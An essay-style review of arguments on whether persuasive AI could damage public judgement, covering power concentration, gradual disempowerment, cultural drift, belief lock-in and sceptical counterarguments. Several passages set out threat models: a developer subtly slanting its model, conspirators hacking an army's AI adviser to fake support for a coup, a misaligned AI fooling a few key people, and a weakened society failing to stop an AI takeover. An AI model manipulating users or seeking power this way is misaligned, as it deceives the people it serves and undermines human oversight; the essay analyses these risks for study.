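AI assistants seem to be ahead of schedule. Even in the pessimistic scenario, good personal assistants came only after ten years, but Kokotajlo calls 2026 the year they arrived. This makes her assistant test look more achievable, but it leaves less time for the effects to build up before AI can plan strategically. If that period is only a year or two, slow selection among ideologies will hardly have started.

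### Power for buyers and power for builders

Persuasive AI could concentrate power in the hands of those who can afford the best systems. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes researchers who think AI that can out-persuade experts could consolidate influence among already powerful actors. The researchers also say cheap persuasion could instead help public defenders, small charities and grassroots activists against richer opponents.

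Which of these happens probably depends on the setting as well as the price. In court, both sides speak, so giving the poorer side a better advocate should narrow the gap. In lobbying, the other side is often absent. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar imagines AI running a separate, intensive campaign to win over each member of Congress, including offers of money and superhuman help with re-election. A cheap chatbot would do little to help a small charity match that.

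Persuasive AI could also give power to the companies that build it, because they decide what it will argue for. A wealthy customer can pay for a campaign, but a developer can influence the advice that everyone gets, including the developer's opponents. In one of Hadshar's invented scenarios, the US president wants to block a merger between the two leading AI companies. Most of the personal AI advisers that citizens use come from those companies, and when citizens ask about the merger, the advisers argue persuasively that it is good for the country. This bias need not be deliberate, because a model might pick it up from training that no one had thought about carefully.

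It is unclear how easily a developer could do this on purpose. Collier observes that models from different companies give similar answers on many controversial subjects, and that attempts to make Grok more partisan have had limited success. Kokotajlo answered that a clever company would be subtler, giving its model only a very slight tilt, spread over many conversations. But the company would then have to measure whether its users' opinions were changing and train the model on the result, which is technically difficult. He doesn't think any company is doing this, partly because no whistleblower has said so. Whistleblowers offer protection while such a project needs human engineers, but would offer less if AI did the work.

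### Persuasion as part of a seizure of power

Davidson and colleagues consider what a head of state or company executive could do with persuasive AI that nobody else had. They expect developers to keep superhuman persuasion from the public for a long time because it would be dangerous, but such leaders might be able to insist on access. A restriction meant to protect the public could therefore give a few people a large advantage.

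In one scenario, a head of state puts the country's most advanced AI under a government agency and keeps its best abilities for himself. His party wins landslide victories with carefully targeted messages. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and takes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, his hold on public opinion is so strong that no one seriously opposes him. Such a takeover would require AI to change many people's views and keep them changed for years, against opponents with AI of their own.

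Their other example requires much less persuasion. Most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser, and a few conspirators hack it so that it tells everyone a coup already has broad support. The officers only have to believe that resistance is hopeless, perhaps for a few hours, and their political views can stay the same. But officers who could phone colleagues or consult a different AI might quickly find out the truth.

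Persuasion may also become less useful as AI advances. Coup leaders have always needed people to follow them, but Davidson and colleagues warn that a ruler with robot soldiers and AI officials loyal only to him could do without human supporters. Influence over the public would still help him get those systems deployed, since voters, judges and generals could refuse until then.

### From worse judgement to catastrophe

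If damage to public judgement is an existential risk factor, its importance depends on how likely it is and how much it raises the chance of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 40% chance that persuasive AI badly damages public judgement, and that this damage raises the risk of existential catastrophe from 10% to 13%. Persuasive AI then adds 1.2 percentage points to the total risk, which would be a lot for something that kills nobody directly. If the damage raises the risk only from 10% to 10.1%, persuasive AI adds just 0.04 points. Most of the evidence about persuasion concerns how likely the damage is, and there is much less evidence about how much it would raise the risk of catastrophe.

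The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) that AI could cause many harms at once, including disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and greater inequality, and that together they could be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. His main reason is that some of these harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can cause unrest, repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, and rich people who are protected from the damage may see little need to act. Disinformation adds false beliefs and distrust, so people can't agree on what the problem is.

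Bales describes three speculative ways this could end in existential catastrophe: a small group gains extreme and lasting power, competition pushes people to hand most decisions to AI, or a weakened society fails to stop an AI takeover. He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong, so he leaves aside possible benefits such as AI helping to detect disinformation, and mentions only in passing that dramatic accidents might lead to better regulation. He also notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far. He aims to show that the danger deserves investigation and does not claim that it is likely.

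In each of his routes, bad judgement makes it harder for people to stop a power grab, but automated armies, surveillance and unequal access to AI are the main means of gaining and keeping power. Hadshar also thinks that interference with people's understanding probably wouldn't produce extreme concentration of power by itself. But in an interview with Qureshi, she argued that gradual erosion of understanding, together with growing economic inequality, could be as dangerous as a deliberate power grab.

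The link to power has some historical support. The note *epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power* points out that control of information has played a significant role in coups and in the decline of democracies. If everyone understood their own interests, a would-be autocrat would struggle to win the majority needed to remove limits on his power, unless he served the majority's interests. The note deliberately makes the optimistic case, but it also says that a strong enough leader could ignore public opinion. And losing a democracy is usually not an existential catastrophe, since many countries have regained theirs.

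History gives less support to the claim that bad judgement leads to permanent ruin. Barnes uses Lysenkoism, the false biology that the Soviet state imposed on its scientists, as an example of what persuasive AI might bring. Lysenkoism did great harm, but the Soviet Union abandoned it in the 1960s. Humanity has also survived with nuclear weapons since 1945, through many periods of propaganda and public confusion. Distrust might even help at times, if a suspicious public refused to let a company or government deploy a dangerous system.

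The best reply is that even temporary bad judgement could do permanent damage. A society that was confused for only five years could, in that time, give an AI system powers that it could never take back. Soviet biologists, by contrast, could return to genetics because the evidence was still there when the politics changed. The argument is therefore strongest if irreversible decisions about AI are close, which is also when ideologies would have the least time to evolve. A small number of executives and officials may make those decisions, in which case the quality of public debate matters mainly through the pressure it puts on them.

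## The case that human beliefs and values could drift with nobody in charge

Human beliefs and values could also change for the worse without any AI or person trying to change them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes how people could lose control of their civilisation through a long series of small steps, most of which would look sensible at the time. A version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at a leading machine-learning conference later that year. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea in Raviv's (2026) *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which presented it as possibly the hardest AI disaster to stop.

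### A society that no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, states and cultures mostly produce things people want, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people in order to function. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated even if its ministers care little about them. This dependence protects people, but it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

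AI could weaken people's influence over governments and companies by replacing their work and judgement. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. AI might also make it easier to act on existing bad incentives. A website that profits from making readers angry currently has to hire writers, some of whom get bored or ashamed, whereas AI could produce the same material continuously.

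Trouble in one area would then spread to the others. Companies that had profited from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and advertising for further replacement, which would make it harder for people to use the state to protect their jobs. Anyone who refused to replace people would tend to lose out to competitors who replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that, even if no AI system seeks power, humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

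### Culture without human carriers

Culture is everything people pass on by teaching and imitation, from recipes to religions. People copy some of it, alter some and forget the rest, so it evolves somewhat as living things do. Jan Kulveit describes the limits on this process in a later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. For example, a million-word cake recipe would not last because nobody could pass it on, and neither would a recipe that killed the cook.

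Kulveit's main example is a prophecy from southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman, Nongqawuse, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. As far as he can tell, nobody believes the prophecy today, because it ruined the community that believed it.

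He compares this with disease. A virus that kills people too quickly spreads poorly among them, but if it lives mainly in another species, its spread no longer depends on keeping people alive. Similarly, an idea that AI systems passed to one another could keep spreading even if it ruined every human community that adopted it.

AI can take over several parts of this process. In the workshop paper *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) distinguishes between producing culture, selecting what reaches people, and taking part as a conversation partner. AI already writes stories, ranks posts, and acts as a companion or therapist. AI agents can also consume culture by reading articles or comparing products for their users, which gives authors a reason to write for the agents. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that new ideas might appear faster than societies could learn to resist the harmful ones.

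An idea can pass from people to AI systems and back again. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested putting glue in pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off, which came from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing her article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. This did little harm because people could easily tell the advice was bad. But a bad idea about how to raise children or whom to trust could take decades to show its effects.

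A reader of Kulveit's essay objected that the Xhosa now number more than nine million, and that the world's culture has not become as hostile to them as it could be, even though most of its ideas can spread without them. This is a good reason to expect that a culture that didn't need people would be indifferent to them, though it could still be dangerous if it competed with them for land, energy and money. Kulveit himself thinks mass self-destruction is less likely than ideas that persuade people to devote resources to spreading them. When another reader asked for examples, Kulveit suggested a belief that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors, a fashion for plugging into machines that produce constant pleasure, and ideologies that claim to have solved morality.

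### Would people put up with it?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, agrees that culture has had to keep people alive and productive, and that losing this limit is a reason for concern. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that even if AI supplied nearly all culture, people would still control the demand for it, because they would own the capital and so have the money. He also argues that people whom AI exploited would visibly do badly and lose status, and that others would copy those who were flourishing.

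That would work only as long as people could recognise flourishing. Today, someone who spends all day on a video app falls behind at work, but this sign that something is wrong would disappear in an economy where AI did all the work. Culture also shapes what people want. If people grew up on stories, jokes and advice from AI, they would judge who was flourishing partly by standards they had learned from it.

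Davidson's stronger objection is that, if AI were aligned, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them that they were about to lose power, and could probably coordinate to prevent it. He therefore expects gradual disempowerment to leave a small elite in charge. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

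In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replied that loyal AI representatives might not be able to solve such coordination problems. If several small states were in an arms race, their AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to make threats they could not withdraw. The author is unsure which would happen, and says it depends on whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

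Formal authority can also outlast real power. The British government still acts in the king's name, though he has very little say in what it does. But drift was only part of how British kings lost their power. Parliament also fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, which suggests that rulers who are losing power often notice and fight back.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as public resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Future conflict might set people who depend on the AI industry against people who have lost their work or independence to it.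 The expectation of very powerful AI could provoke such a conflict before the AI arrives.

Sahoo argues that cultural disempowerment would be hard to notice, because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. People whose wages fall know they have lost something, as the machine-breakers did when they failed to stop industrialisation, but people whose values have changed may feel fine. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since both protest and contentment could fit it. Sahoo also overstates the evidence by claiming that recommendation algorithms have already been shown to radicalise politics across society. Research on whether such algorithms trap people in echo chambers is mixed, and reviews have reached no firm conclusion.

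### Corruption by AI that is trying to help

The computer engineer Wei Dai worries that even a well-meaning AI could corrupt human values by accident. Image-recognition programs work well on pictures like those they were trained on but can make absurd mistakes on unusual ones. Dai suspects that human values may likewise lead to sensible judgements in familiar situations but nearly random ones elsewhere. AI could put people in unfamiliar situations very quickly, by giving them new powers before their moral thinking had adapted, or pleasures they couldn't resist. An AI that searched for whatever a person would like best might, in effect, be searching for whatever was most likely to fool that person's judgement.

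An AI might also find moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. For example, a billionaire might ask an honest AI how to do the most good and get a forty-step argument for spending her fortune on creating vast numbers of simple, mildly contented digital minds. Neither she nor the AI can find a mistake in it. If there is one, later events won't expose it, because the minds will exist and be contented, as the AI said they would.

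People have some protection, because they can check their gut reactions against careful reasoning. Human reasoning has also coped well with a world very different from the one it evolved in. Most people would distrust a forty-step argument with a strange conclusion. Dai accepts that this helps, but points out that intuition and reasoning can fail together, especially when someone wants the conclusion to be true.

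In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says that defending against AI persuasion may require solving "metaphilosophy", the question of what makes philosophical reasoning correct, and that this could take decades. That seems too demanding as a general rule, since people can resist a great deal of bad persuasion without settling how philosophy works. The claim is more convincing for questions like the billionaire's. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Dai discusses whether AI's philosophical ability must lag behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that developers can reward an AI for writing a program that runs or a proof that passes a check, but they have no similar test for a moral argument.

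### Handing over judgement willingly

People may also let AI decide things because it decides better than they do. If a doctor's AI catches illnesses that she misses, she should listen to it, and a hospital that ignored it would lose patients. A reader of Kulveit's essay imagined the same process in politics, with voters repeatedly letting AI do more with less supervision because each time they do, everyone gets richer and nothing bad happens.

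This drift could begin long before AI can work alone. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude for signs that AI undermines users' judgement, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects such effects to gradual disempowerment. The second paper predicts that people will first face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, competition could spread both their work and the values it reflects, even though a person would still approve everything.

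Davidson thinks handing decisions over to AI could be very good. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so if AI really were aligned, refusing to let it take over might be a grave mistake. He compares human oversight of such AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. His argument is persuasive when people know what they want and need help getting it. It is less clear that they should also let AI tell them what to want, because people who never make decisions don't learn to make good ones.

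Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the opposing case, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about twenty companies compete to sell AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. People gain an advantage by using it, and they come to favour ideologies that make this seem right. They become less interested in the distant future and prefer AI that plays down the risks. They could still buy truthful AI and learn the truth at any time, but most would rather not, and they dismiss its warnings as attacks on their status. More careful people use AI less and start fewer companies, so they gradually lose influence.

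### How errors could harden

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose a way that people and AI could become stuck in a shared mistake. Language models learn from what people write and which answers they prefer. People learn from the models, and developers then train new models on what those people write and prefer. If each side treats the other as an independent source, both count the same evidence more than once.

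Here is a made-up example. Let *h* be how strongly people believe something, from 0 to 1, and *m* how strongly a language model's answers support it. People start at 0.2 and the model at 0.8. In each round, people move a fraction *a* = 0.3 of the way towards the model, and the model moves a fraction *b* = 0.1 of the way towards people. After one round they are at 0.38 and 0.74, and they eventually meet at

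(*b*·*h*₀ + *a*·*m*₀) / (*a* + *b*) = (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.65.

The truth doesn't appear in this formula. They end up closer to the model's starting point because people move faster than it does.

Now suppose the true value is 0.2, and in each round evidence from sources other than the model also moves people 5% of the way towards it. Both sides eventually return to 0.2, but people's belief first rises to about 0.58, and the error then takes about sixty rounds to halve. People can stay wrong for a long time despite a steady supply of independent evidence if that evidence is weak compared with the model's influence.

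Qiu and colleagues' own model is more pessimistic. In it, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement, and the AI combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result. *N* is the number of people plus the AI, *λ*₁ is how much the AI trusts each person's belief, and *λ*₂ is how much each person trusts the AI's. A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally reliable as one's own. If (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the true number. If it is more than 1, the probability that they do is zero, and the group becomes ever more certain of a false answer. With 100 people and one AI, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough to cause this.

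This happens even though people keep taking measurements. New measurements add information at a steady rate, but double-counting makes the group's confidence grow exponentially, so each new measurement has less influence on what the group believes.

The low threshold is less alarming than it looks. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each person's view as a group gets larger, so trust might fall as *N* rises. The people in this model also never talk to one another. And the theorem doesn't specify the size of the final error, so a group could be permanently wrong by only a trivial amount.

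They next simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each playing a person with an opinion taken from Reddit. Another copy played a trusted expert but only summarised the group's views. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and how history should judge the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. On all four, opinions clustered near one extreme. But copies of one model, following instructions about how much to trust an expert, may agree much more easily than people would, and the copies received no new evidence during the simulation.

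Their real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how closely related those concepts were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. The variety of concepts on these subjects fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. On the main measure, the trend also turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

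The drops at the updates are the most interesting result, because most other causes would change gradually. But Qiu and colleagues aren't certain why the drops happened, and they call the evidence preliminary. What people type to a chatbot is also only indirect evidence of what they believe. Someone might ask fewer moral questions because the new version is better at fixing code, with no change in their morals. The study gives some reason to look for a feedback loop, but it does not show that people came to believe anything false or that they would have found it hard to change their minds.

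### What plays the role of evidence for values?

People can interrupt the loop on factual questions by checking facts for themselves, and developers can do so by training models on tasks where a computer checks the answer. It is less clear what would correct a shared mistake about values.

Bad experiences and rebellious children correct some of this drift, though AI tutors like those Barnes described could weaken both. Argument between people with different upbringings also helps, provided they didn't all get their arguments from the same few AI models. Dai thinks we may need a breakthrough so convincing that everyone agrees on how to reflect on values. He adds that people partly use morality to compete for status, which few want to admit.

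AI might help keep human values from drifting. A participant in *Dialogue*, an online debate about whether good is a "natural abstraction", proposes that language models since GPT-4 understand what it means to be good and no longer just mirror human values. If that is right, people could improve their values by learning from AI, as they do from a good teacher. But a model that agrees with thoughtful people was also trained on a lot of their writing, so the agreement isn't strong evidence that either is right.

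The difficulty is clearest in an example from the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he imagined a culture that had come to see keeping "legacy" humans alive as irresponsible, because the same resources could run perhaps millions of virtual beings who were more sympathetic. People in that culture might regard this change in values as moral progress, as we regard the abolition of slavery. To call the change corruption, we would have to explain what the abolitionists' reasoning had that theirs lacked, and disliking the result would not be a sufficient reason.

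### Is this just ordinary change?

Cultural change has nearly always been unplanned. Nobody decided that Latin should turn into French or that European gentlemen should stop fighting duels. Many medieval Christians would have seen the decline of faith in modern Europe as a disaster, but most modern Europeans don't. If our descendants' values merely differ from ours, that isn't evidence of a catastrophe.

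Cultural change was not especially safe before AI either. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, partly because the harm fell mainly on the enslaved. Kulveit notes that the worst ideologies to survive have tended to direct their harm at outsiders. A culture's need for living people therefore did little to prevent cruelty, but it tended to eliminate ideas that destroyed everyone who held them. AI could remove that protection, which is the one that matters most for humanity's survival.

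A decline in people's ability to reject strange new values would be a more useful sign of danger than the values themselves. Dissenters have usually been able to earn a living, raise children in their own way and win converts, even if it took generations. This would be much harder if employers preferred AI to human workers, and if a few similar models supplied the news, the schooling and most of their neighbours' advice. It is unclear whether such a culture could last indefinitely. Jedlička expects AI to develop differently in the United States, Europe and China because their laws and institutions differ. If so, people in one region could see another's culture getting worse and avoid copying it, provided they hadn't come to rely on the same AI.

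## The case that AI influence is unlikely to be catastrophic

AI influence can do lasting harm only if it changes what many people think, or what a few powerful people think, whether an AI, a government or nobody in particular directs it. Simon accepts that AI can change minds, but he thinks that getting people to listen is harder than persuading a willing listener, and that changing views people already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, whether the people using it mean well or badly.

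### The price of attention

Experiments on AI persuasion recruit people who have agreed to take part, so the AI doesn't have to win their attention. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion". The volunteers put up with long, detailed messages, and their willingness to talk suggests that they don't hold their opinions very strongly. A canvasser at someone's door may have only a few seconds to speak. In the experiments, AI persuaded people best in long discussions packed with information. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers helped run some of the largest experiments, says it is unclear how many people would choose to have such discussions outside a study. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to follow little political news, and that AI will reinforce their habits more than it changes them.

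Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what attention costs. In their experiments, a chatbot and a video of a human advocate were about equally persuasive. Each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that US states charge their own residents, and about five percentage points of the increase remained after a month. The researchers then worked out what it would cost a campaign to reach people in each way. In the published version, a chatbot costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. The preprint has almost the same figures:

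| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, with adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to it | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, with similar adverts and a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, with people from a paid survey website | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

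A campaign with $10 million could therefore persuade 100,000 people with adverts, or roughly 130,000 to 210,000 with a chatbot if it could find enough people willing to talk. That might decide a close election, but it falls far short of permanent control of a country. Finding enough people would be difficult. Of 8,253 people who saw the advert offering a reward, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

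Even this modest advantage for AI depends on an assumption that favours the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video advert's effect in a survey would carry over to real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and did not discount the chatbot's effect. At 14%, the advert would have cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

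However, the estimate relies on old models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer models had about one and a half times the immediate effect of campaign adverts on views about immigration. If the lasting effect grew by as much and conversations cost the same, the chatbot's price would fall to about $32–50. But a more persuasive chatbot still would not influence people who never reply to it.

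Nearly all of the chatbot's cost in these estimates comes from recruiting people, since running the model cost only about five cents per conversation. A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have to recruit them, so on the same assumptions it would pay about $1 per persuaded voter. The real figure would be higher, because someone who wants help with a tax return may not be willing to discuss immigration. Still, the attention argument is much stronger against a campaign that has to find an audience than against a developer or misaligned AI that already has one.

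### Why people are hard to fool

People may hear a message and still not believe it. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. His argument starts from how communication evolves. Animals keep sending signals only if doing so benefits them on average, and other animals keep responding only if they benefit too. If responding usually harmed listeners, evolution would favour those who ignored the signals.

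In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives the example of a gazelle that jumps on the spot when it sees a pack of wild dogs. An old or injured gazelle can't do this, so the jumping is reliable evidence that the gazelle would outrun the dogs. By contrast, communication between a foetus and its mother breaks down because the foetus benefits from getting more food than is best for her, and has no reliable way to show how much it needs. Each produces large amounts of hormones to counter the other's, and the foetus ends up with about as much food as before.

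Humans depend on communication far more than other apes do. Mercier thinks they could become so open to what others told them only because they also became good at checking it and judging whom to trust, a combination he calls "open vigilance". When people can't check a claim or argue with its source, they tend to stick with what they already think. He therefore believes the main problem today is that people reject true claims. Most people who distrust vaccines, for instance, have heard the correct information and not believed it.

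If he is right, better propaganda may make people more suspicious, because a polished argument is less convincing when anyone can produce one. He also expects AI's persuasive ability to level off not far above that of the most charismatic people. One possible reason is that persuasion is harder than chess to learn by trial and error. A chess program can play the same position a million times to see which move wins, but a persuader faces people who change, talk to one another and resent being manipulated. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives two historical examples that offer some support. MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, had little success, and faked photographs have long been possible without doing much harm.

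The obvious objection is that people did not evolve to deal with AI, just as they did not evolve to deal with cheap junk food. Mercier accepts the comparison but finds it fairly encouraging, because he says overweight people exceed their calorie target by only about 10% even when cheap food is abundant. This is less reassuring than he suggests, since a small daily excess can make someone very ill over twenty years. The comparison supports the worry about slow drift more than the idea that people are safe.

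AI may also make some of the clues people use to judge a speaker less reliable. Someone who can talk fluently about kidney disease has usually studied it for years, and someone who spends hours helping a stranger is usually either kind or after something. Neither inference works for a language model. Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that the training that makes conversational AI useful may also give it qualities that get past people's defences, even if it is accurate and nobody intends to deceive. In pilot studies Tomaino describes, many participants thought AI couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. People who believe this may not think to ask what the AI is trying to achieve.

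*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro et al., 2026) offers some evidence for Mercier's side. The study followed 770 people who discussed subjects such as climate change with leading language models, and found that the models persuaded only those who were psychologically susceptible. But these people were persuaded partly through their trust in AI, so the susceptible group could grow as people come to trust AI more.

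A reviewer of *Not Born Yesterday* at the website Traditions of Conflict agrees that people are less gullible than many assume but doubts that deception is rare or usually fails. Both points could be true, because a fraudster whom 99% of people ignore can still make a living from the rest. An AI trying to gain power might likewise need to fool only a few people in the right jobs, though it would also have to avoid alarming everyone else.

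### An adviser who has earned trust

Mercier's argument is strongest when the persuader is a stranger. According to his book, as quoted in Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation*, changing people's minds takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". An AI that has given someone good advice for years could have all of these. Barnes argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* that an AI doesn't have to convince people permanently in a single conversation, so long as they trust it more than other sources and come back before the effect wears off.

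The evolutionary argument also concerns averages. Someone who follows an adviser that is nearly always right gains a great deal on average, so it makes sense for her to keep listening. But the average gain does not protect her if a rare false answer leads her to do something irreversible. Vigilance also would not stop the kind of persuasion Binder describes, where the AI uses true evidence to recommend things that benefit both the user and itself, because every recommendation would pass an honest check.

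Mercier accepts that people can change their minds. Many individual Westerners came to support gay marriage over the past forty years, and he thinks this happened because they heard arguments for it again and again from family, friends and colleagues. He doubts that AI could bring about many changes like this, because the public can pay attention to only a few issues at a time. But people could also hear such arguments from an AI companion, and Mercier says he doesn't know much about language models and might be underestimating them.

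Sceptics can answer that trust depends on performance. If an adviser keeps exaggerating, people notice and stop listening. This check should work well for advice about car repairs or the weather, but less well where mistakes stay hidden, as in advice about whether a colleague is loyal.

### Rivals and resistance

Even a very persuasive AI would face opposition, and if both sides in an election have equally good chatbots, their efforts may largely cancel out. American campaigns seem to have little effect in general elections, where voters know each candidate's party and hear from both sides. They seem to have more effect in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels give less guidance. New questions about AI may be more like those votes, because many people haven't yet formed a view and their party may not have one either.

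In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mercier adds that better tools should help honest sources as well as dishonest ones. Suppose someone reads 97 reliable news stories for every three false ones. If AI doubled the appeal of false stories, this person might read three more of them, but if it made reliable stories only 10% more appealing, they might read nearly ten more of those. Mercier accepts that propagandists might use AI more readily than respectable newspapers do, but he expects the difference to be very small. However, counting stories leaves out how much each one matters, and one false report on the night of a coup could do more damage than a thousand about celebrities.

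Competition may also prevent anyone from gaining too much power (the "efficient market for power" argument from *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*). A party whose messages suddenly began winning over its opponents would attract journalists, investigators and imitators. This protection depends on competitors having access to similar tools. A head of state who kept the best system secret would face much weaker competition, at least until others caught up.

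For competition to protect people, competing systems must also make different mistakes. Suppose a minister consults four AI advisers, each of which is wrong about a certain kind of question 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong together is one in 10,000. If the errors come from the same training text, or from the same practice of rewarding confident answers, the chance could be as high as one in ten, and the advisers' agreement would make the minister feel safer than she was. Competition would then protect people well against a company that slanted its own chatbot, but poorly against a bias that every company's chatbot shared.

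### AI as a normal technology

Institutions may have time to adjust even if AI becomes extremely persuasive. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the view of it as an autonomous superintelligence. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products, each of which happens at its own pace. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators.

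They also argue that test scores are a poor guide to how useful a system is in practice. Narayanan's slide presentation of the same ideas, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a "big gap between models and products". By this reasoning, a chatbot that beats champion debaters in an experiment is still far from a system that governments rely on. In the intervening years, courts could decide how to treat AI evidence, and ministries could learn when to get a second opinion on an AI's advice.

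In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. People have taken up chatbots faster than Kokotajlo predicted. This doesn't refute their theory, which is mainly about adoption in high-stakes work, but it makes the theory less useful as an argument against the danger from trusted advisers. A hospital may need years to let an AI prescribe drugs, but a minister can ask a chatbot about tomorrow's vote without changing any official procedure.

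*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the inference that AI is like earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. The effects may be gradual only at first. Unlike electricity, AI can help design its own successor, and AI companies now use it in their research. If that speeds up progress enough, institutions may still be adjusting to one generation of AI advisers when a much more capable one arrives.

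### AI that corrects mistakes

AI persuasion could also improve public judgement. Mercier notes that people who give a confident wrong answer to a logic puzzle change their minds quite easily when someone shows them a good argument. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can respond to each reader's private objections, and it can keep answering for as long as the reader raises them. In one experiment, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Simon suggests that governments and public bodies could use such systems to counter conspiracy theories or to help people give up smoking.

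If AI did this widely, it would weaken the argument that persuasive AI damages society's judgement just when society needs it to handle dangerous technology. A public with fewer false beliefs might notice problems sooner. True claims may even have a built-in advantage, because attentive people seem to respond well to evidence, and true claims usually have more evidence behind them.

The attention argument also limits how much AI can correct false beliefs, since the people who hold them most firmly may be the least willing to discuss them with a machine. Someone also has to decide which beliefs need correcting. That is easy for the shape of the earth, but a government that used AI to correct its citizens' views on immigration would be doing much of what critics of persuasive AI fear.

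### Small, temporary or less urgent

Mercier thinks AI's influence will be small. If that is right, Linch is wrong to expect AI to far exceed the best human persuaders, an AI with its own goals would struggle to win enough cooperation to take control, and the aggressive ideologies Barnes describes would spread more slowly. Gradual disempowerment could still happen, because it depends mostly on AI making people unnecessary to the economy and the state, and a company can replace its workers without persuading them of anything.

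Others could accept that the influence will be large but expect people to recover from it, helped by competition and institutional adjustment. In a bad case, a country might have ten years of terrible politics before its courts, voters and newspapers learned to cope. This view answers the claims about value lock-in and permanent rule, including Linch's worry that AI could entrench preferences that people would have rejected on better reflection. It doesn't fully answer the argument from irreversible decisions, because a country could recover its judgement after giving up control of something it couldn't take back.

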